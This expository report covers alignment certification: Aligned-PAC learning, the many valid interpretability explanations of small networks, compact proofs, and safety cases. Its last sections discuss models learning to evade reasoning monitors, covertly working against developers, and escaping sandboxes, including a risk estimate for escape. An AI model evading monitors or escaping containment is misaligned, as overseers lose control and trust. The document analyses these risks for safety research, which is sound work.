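Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose replacing a single complete statement with many partial ones. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends a standard theory of learning called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In PAC learning, a learner sees random examples from a distribution and must find, with high probability, a rule with nearly the lowest possible average loss on that distribution. A PAC guarantee doesn't establish that the loss measures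 what people want.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. Suppose a hazard appears in one of every 100,000 situations. A new model reduces the imitation loss by 0.001 in routine driving but no longer avoids obstacles, which adds a loss of 1 in every hazard. The hazards raise the average loss by only 0.00001, so the new model has a lower average loss even though it is much more dangerous.

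In Aligned-PAC learning, each requirement, or proxy, has its own loss function $\ell$, its own distribution $\mathcal D$ of situations, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement might cover routine driving and another only hazards. The requirements themselves come from a distribution $\mathcal T$, and the aim is to find a model $h$ that minimises the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement:

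$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell(h,x)>\tau\ \Big]$$

Once a model meets a requirement, doing better on it brings no further credit. A self-driving car, for example, can't make up for hitting obstacles by imitating routine driving more accurately. Training exposes the model to only some of the requirements, so alignment depends on whether it generalises from those to the rest.

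The framework already provides a certificate for a finished model. An evaluator draws new requirements at random, tests the model on a few new situations for each, and accepts the model only if it passes every time. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the evaluator wants to be sure that the model violates at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. The theorem requires 922 requirements with 35 situations each, or 32,270 tests in all. A model that doesn't meet this standard has at most a 1% chance of being accepted.

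The proof is short. If a model violates a requirement by more than 0.1, testing that requirement in 35 random situations detects the violation at least half the time. If the model violates more than 1% of requirements by that much, testing a randomly drawn requirement this way has at least a 0.5% chance of detecting a violation. The chance that 922 such draws all fail to detect one is below 1%.

This argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it avoids the difficulties of analysing training dynamics. But the model has to be fixed before the evaluation, and if the developers use the results to improve it, they need new requirements to test it again. Excluding rare violations also takes many requirements. To reduce the permitted share of violated requirements from 1% to one in a million, the evaluator needs about 9.2 million. The certificate also covers only average losses, so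 it doesn't identify the model's algorithm or its objective.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove a theorem about finding a model that satisfies all the requirements seen in training. Their procedure trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to requirements that earlier models violated, and then picks one at random for each use. With 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem guarantees success after training 36,845 models, though fewer may be enough in practice.

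The theorem assumes that some model satisfies every requirement by a margin, and that training finds a good enough model in every round. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't claim that stochastic gradient descent always finds one. A proof about training dynamics could in principle establish the second assumption. The guarantee would still cover only the requirements used in training, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when a model that meets those requirements will also meet new ones.

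They also stress that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution of requirements. The intended goal enters the mathematics only through that distribution. If it contains thousands of near-duplicates and omits something important, a model can pass every test without doing what people want. If an evaluator had written requirements for the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues with the coin always at the far right, the agents would have passed, and the certificate would have been correct about those requirements.

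The probability assigned to each requirement also matters. If the requirements that rule out catastrophic failures have a total probability of 0.5%, a certificate that permits a 1% violation rate allows a model to violate all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI system to propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it may share blind spots with the model it is testing.

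Many useful certificates don't need a complete account of what people want, which is the best reply to the argument from specification. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, a model must prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof checker tests for exactly the intended result. A proof that a network has learned an induction head needs a definition of an induction head, but no theory of human values. Developers could also certify that a model lacks a particular dangerous property, if they can define it. The specification problem is most severe for a certificate that a general-purpose model pursues the right objective, because the certificate would need a formal description of that objective for every situation it covers.

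## How proofs about training and interpretability can support each other

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a trained language model has learned an induction head. A theorem might guarantee that 99% of training runs produce one, but only if the data and optimiser satisfy its assumptions, and it can't show whether this model is from the other 1%. The developer can also use mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineer the model's internal computation. This method can be applied whatever data or optimiser produced the weights, but a proposed mechanism can fit every measurement and still be wrong, or be one of several that fit equally well.

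### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their simplest example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Several algorithms do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

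Interpretability researchers often first look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. A match is perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the neurons. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

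The same neuron can be read as computing two different functions. Suppose its activation is $x+y$, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

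These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit counts as new if it contains one more connection that makes no difference, and a neuron that computes $x+y$ does the same thing whether we call it OR or AND. It is more worrying that two different algorithms both got a perfect score on a causal test in the same network. As Méloux and colleagues discuss, people who only want to predict and control a model can accept several explanations that all let them do so. A certificate also has to cover inputs that nobody has tried, so it matters if the rival explanations disagree about those inputs. Choosing the simplest explanation never narrowed them to one. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

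### How far researchers trust interpretability

Biderman and colleagues count some interpretability research among the most promising work on how training produces behaviour. But they caution that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single moment in training. When Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the neurons involved kept changing. A certificate that named particular neurons might therefore soon be out of date. In other settings, even the high-level mechanisms differ from one training run to another.

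Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features, which researchers then try to interpret. Two autoencoders trained from different starting weights can learn different features, and autoencoders also find plausible features in untrained networks. Finding a feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that training produced it.

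Biderman and colleagues also describe an explanation that failed for a reason connected with training. Researchers once hoped to explain networks through neurons that respond to only one class of output, but these neurons turned out to harm performance, and later work found that they were left over from early training. Biderman and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a hypothesis and testing it on inputs changed so that the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail.

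### What theory can add to an inspection

To run such a test, a researcher needs a list of candidate mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has a systematic method for choosing candidate algorithms. For XOR, they counted 56 logical formulas that a network of depth three could implement. A theorem about training can shorten the list. In the two-layer network of Muşat and colleagues, symmetry leaves only 19 numbers to measure. Kawata and colleagues' proof gives two candidates for the copying task and identifies where in the weight matrix each would appear. The list may still be incomplete, because it omits any mechanism that the theorem's assumptions exclude.

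A theorem can also show where to look for failures. Suppose a researcher can't tell from a larger network's weights whether it solves regression problems by one fixed gradient step or by least squares. The two may give similar answers on prompts like those in training. The formula of Zhang and colleagues predicts that a one-step layer will get the slope badly wrong when the inputs vary much more than in training, while least squares will still be exact. The researcher can then rule out one of the two by testing a batch of prompts with scaled-up inputs, without trying every kind of distribution shift.

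Theory can also be used to test the assumptions behind interpretability tools. Many interpretability methods are built on the assumption that a network represents each feature by a single direction in its activation space, and that only a few features are active at once. Wang and colleagues' derivation of features from training data suggests that whether these assumptions hold depends on the task. For XOR, each predicted pattern is one list of real numbers, so a single direction is enough. For modular addition, the patterns are waves, and each takes up two directions because the network needs both a cosine and a sine to locate a number on a circle. A cosine wave is also well away from zero for most numbers, so every frequency the network uses is active on most inputs and the features aren't sparse. A method that searched for rarely active, single directions would probably describe that network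 poorly.

Finally, developers can use theory to decide when during training to inspect a model. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads form abruptly early in training, that in-context learning is sometimes limited to an early stage, and that language models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it. Inspecting only the final weights could miss all of this. In the simplified network of Muşat and colleagues, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the number of pairs in the prompt. If a trial run with 16 pairs forms one at step 2,000, a developer could expect one near step 8,000 with 32 pairs and save more checkpoints around then. If it doesn't appear, the developer has learned with little extra compute that the run probably violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

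### What inspection can add to a theorem

Theorists need to know which function of the weights to track during training, and for modular addition they learned this from reverse engineering. Inspection can also help check whether a theorem applies to a given network. Nichani and colleagues proved their theorem for a network with most of the weights set to zero, after seeing that those weights stayed small. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to another network can measure whether the corresponding weights are small.

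Inspection also shows which algorithm a model learned when a theorem proves only that training can produce any of several. For example, if some runs produce an induction head and others a positional shortcut, a researcher can tell which one a model has by measuring two links in its attention matrix.

Researchers can also use inspection to test the causal claims behind a theory. In a 2024 experiment that Biderman and colleagues describe, Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax, and that their grammar improved soon afterwards. Because the timing could have been a coincidence, the researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. A theorem that predicted both events, but not that one depended on the other, would have missed the mechanism.

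### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress in the science of training by three abilities, each of which requires the ones before it. The first is to predict a property of the model from its training set-up before the run ends, and preferably before it begins. The second is to notice when a run is heading toward an undesirable result and intervene in time to redirect it. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

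The copying task of Kawata and colleagues is a small example of how proofs and inspection would work together. Someone who computes the max-sum ratio from the training data can predict which mechanism the network will learn, at least when the ratio is clearly high or low. Intervening during training requires inspection, because the shortcut doesn't show up in the loss. A developer who saw the shortcut link growing faster could add sequences with other gaps, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that this would work once training is under way. Kawata and colleagues also use their theory to design training data, by calculating which mixture of gaps needs the least compute.

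Developers can predict a large model's loss and, to some extent, its scores on certain benchmarks. But even when the dataset and its order are fixed, nobody can reliably predict which passages the model will memorise without first training it. Partly trained versions of the model give better forecasts than smaller models trained to the end, so the path of training contains useful information, but these forecasts still weren't good enough to rely on.

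Work on designing training to produce a chosen result has hardly begun. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their share of its workforce, according to US labour statistics. Matching women's share of the training images to that figure isn't enough, and no current training method does it. An objective is much harder to specify than a percentage, so developers are a long way from being able to design a model's objective.

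Biderman and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually design training procedures that guarantee the properties they want. They warn that someone could gain this ability without understanding why the procedures work, for instance by fitting a curve to past runs or by trying many configurations until one works. This is a serious defect for certification, because a certificate consists largely of a list of the conditions under which its claim stops being true, and a fitted curve comes with no such list.

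### Compact proofs

Interpretability can also support a proof without any theory of training. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of how a trained network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer softmax transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were trained from different random seeds, and on average they got 99.92% of all inputs right. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and four numbers was the longest input for which the researchers could feasibly check every case.

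The researchers reverse engineered one network that finds the largest number in a list, then confirmed the explanation on the others. The network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number increases by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4. For the input 5, 9, 2, 7, this puts 92% of the attention on the 9. The input 8, 9, 8, 8 is harder because the three 8s together get 47% of the attention and the 9 gets 53%. A network that copies all numbers equally well still answers 9.

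Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A mistaken explanation of the network can make the certificate weak but not false.

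Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways to carry this out. Four of them show the trade-off between length and strength, with the bounds averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of the attention scores | 2 million | 70.2% |
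| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention computes a weighted average. To cover the input 5, 9, 2, 7, it is roughly enough to check inputs such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7, in every order. If the output favours 9 whenever the remaining places hold copies of one number, it also favours 9 when they hold a mixture. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than checking every input, and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

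To make the proofs even shorter, Gross and colleagues used the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. This let them treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst about how the network copies them. The proofs lose accuracy because of such assumptions. Suppose one component adds 0 to a score for some inputs and 10 for others, and a second component adds 0 and −10 for the same inputs. The sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each component separately must allow for a sum of −10, which never occurs. The third proof avoids some of this loss by moving the predictable part of one component into the other. Without this step, its guarantee falls by half.

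The shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the mechanism and left fewer quantities for the program to look up in the weights case by case. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks that better fitted the description "attention depends only on size". This relationship was only moderate, accounting for about 41% of the variation even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

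Gross and colleagues repeated the exercise on 604 more networks with inputs of other lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test for explanations of a network's mechanism, however researchers found them, because a good explanation should allow a short proof of a strong bound. It also lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The test might help to choose between rival explanations like those Méloux and colleagues found, since an explanation that misdescribes the internals should need a longer proof or give a weaker bound. It wouldn't help with their XOR network, because anyone can prove its accuracy by trying all four inputs.

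The theorem in that example is about accuracy on a specified distribution, not the mechanism that produces it. The strongest bound comes from the proof that ignores the mechanism completely. The success of the short proofs indirectly supports the explanation.

### Why compact proofs are hard to scale

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is noise. Every explanation leaves out small parts of the network that seem to have no structure, and a proof has to assume that these parts cause as much error as possible. For example, each layer of a 30-layer network might double the error from the layer below in the worst case, but leave it unchanged in practice. An error of 0.001 would then remain 0.001, but the proof would have to allow for an error of about a million.

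Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single layer when they separately approximated each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce the attention scores. The actual errors were small, but the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such errors often don't build up for reasons that have no short explanation. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they concede that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

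They suggest replacing worst cases with estimates of what typically happens, but that would give up the guarantee. A theorem about training might offer an alternative if it showed that the leftover weights behave like independent random numbers. Errors from independent sources mostly cancel, so the bound could be much tighter and would hold except in a small, known fraction of runs. Existing proofs about training don't help much here, because their setups usually make the leftover weights exactly zero.

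### Combining a theorem with a test

When neither a proof about training nor an inspection is conclusive, a developer can still combine them as evidence. Take some invented numbers. An interpretability test reports algorithm A in 95% of the models that use it, and mistakenly in 20% of those that don't. If $p$ is the probability of A before the test, a positive result raises it to

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p+0.2\,(1-p)}$$

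A developer with no idea what training produces might start from $p=0.5$, and a positive test result would raise that to 0.83. If a theorem shows that 90% of runs with this procedure produce A, the developer can start from 0.9 instead, and the same result gives 0.98. The chance of being wrong falls from about one in six to about one in forty, even though the test is no better.

The calculation can be badly wrong if the theorem's assumptions fail. For example, the real data might be less varied than the theorem requires, and only 20% of runs might produce A. The developer would still calculate 0.98, but the correct figure would be 0.54, so nearly half the models that pass the test would use some other algorithm.

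Misplaced trust also does harm after a negative result. If the prior probability of A is 0.5, a negative result lowers it to 0.06, which most people would take as a clear warning. If the prior is 0.9, the same result lowers it only to 0.36, and a developer under pressure to release the model might decide that the test was wrong.

A developer who doubts the assumptions can include that doubt in the calculation. If they think the assumptions hold with probability 0.7, and would guess 0.5 if they didn't, the starting probability is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78$, and a positive result raises it to 0.94. But the 0.7 has to come from measurements of the real run rather than from a theorem, and nobody knows which measurements would be enough for assumptions about text.

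The test's error rates are another weak point, because researchers can measure them only on models whose algorithm they already know. These are mostly small models trained on artificial data, which also satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A real model could therefore violate those assumptions and also make the test less accurate than measured. When only 20% of runs produce A, an increase in the test's false positive rate from 20% to 60% lowers the probability that a model with a positive result learned A from 0.54 to 0.28.

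The networks of Méloux and colleagues suggest an extreme case, in which a rival algorithm passes the test as easily as A does. A positive result then leaves the developer's probability of A unchanged, at 0.5 without a theorem or 0.9 with one, because only the theory distinguishes the two algorithms.

### Evidence in a safety case

A developer could use such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case,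 but acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include cleaning up training data so that agents don't earn reward by cheating, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, adds that another member of staff must write a dissent report on flaws in the safety case, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi isn't sure all this would be enough, but thinks full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice.

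OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors that read it. This guideline already relies on a claim about training dynamics. It is sensible because a grader can't directly reward reasoning it never sees, but rewarding answers could still change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that training on one output of a network can change another. A theorem about how much rewards for answers alter the reasoning would prove much less than a certificate of the model's objective, but it would apply directly to a safeguard that developers want to use.

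Theory could also be useful after something has gone wrong. 卜 reports that the guidelines require researchers to investigate the causes of serious misbehaviour in the training dynamics, either by removing selected elements or by resampling. Many such experiments are possible on a large run, and each takes time and compute, so a theory that ranked the likely causes would be valuable even if it certified nothing.

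thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026, and that their first assessments will complement OpenAI's safety cases. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will assess several claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers' intentions. For this, it will have access to checkpoints, training data and records of interventions.

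Evidence about training incentives and evidence about a model's internals could support each other, as the theorem and the test do. Assessing the incentives indicates how likely training was to produce a subversive model, and analyzing the internals can check whether it did. Nobody can yet put reliable numbers on either. A theorem about incentives would need a formal definition of subversion and a theory of reinforcement learning in language models, and neither is available.

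Reviewers also have to decide how much weight to give an argument about alignment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI concedes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on sandboxes and keeps frontier models off the live internet. Alignment becomes more important once models have broader access, so evidence about what a model has learned would matter most at deployment. That stage needs its own safety case because, as The Indian Express notes, the September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment inside or outside the company.

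That evidence and the sandbox are not independent layers of protection, because a model with a harmful objective might search for the weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a harmful objective, and the sandbox fails in 1% of ordinary tests. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 in 5,000, but if a model with a harmful objective gets out half the time, the risk is 1 in 100. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox, which is a better guide than ordinary use to how often such a model would escape. A model still needs the sandbox even if an inspection leaves a 98% probability that it has no harmful objective.
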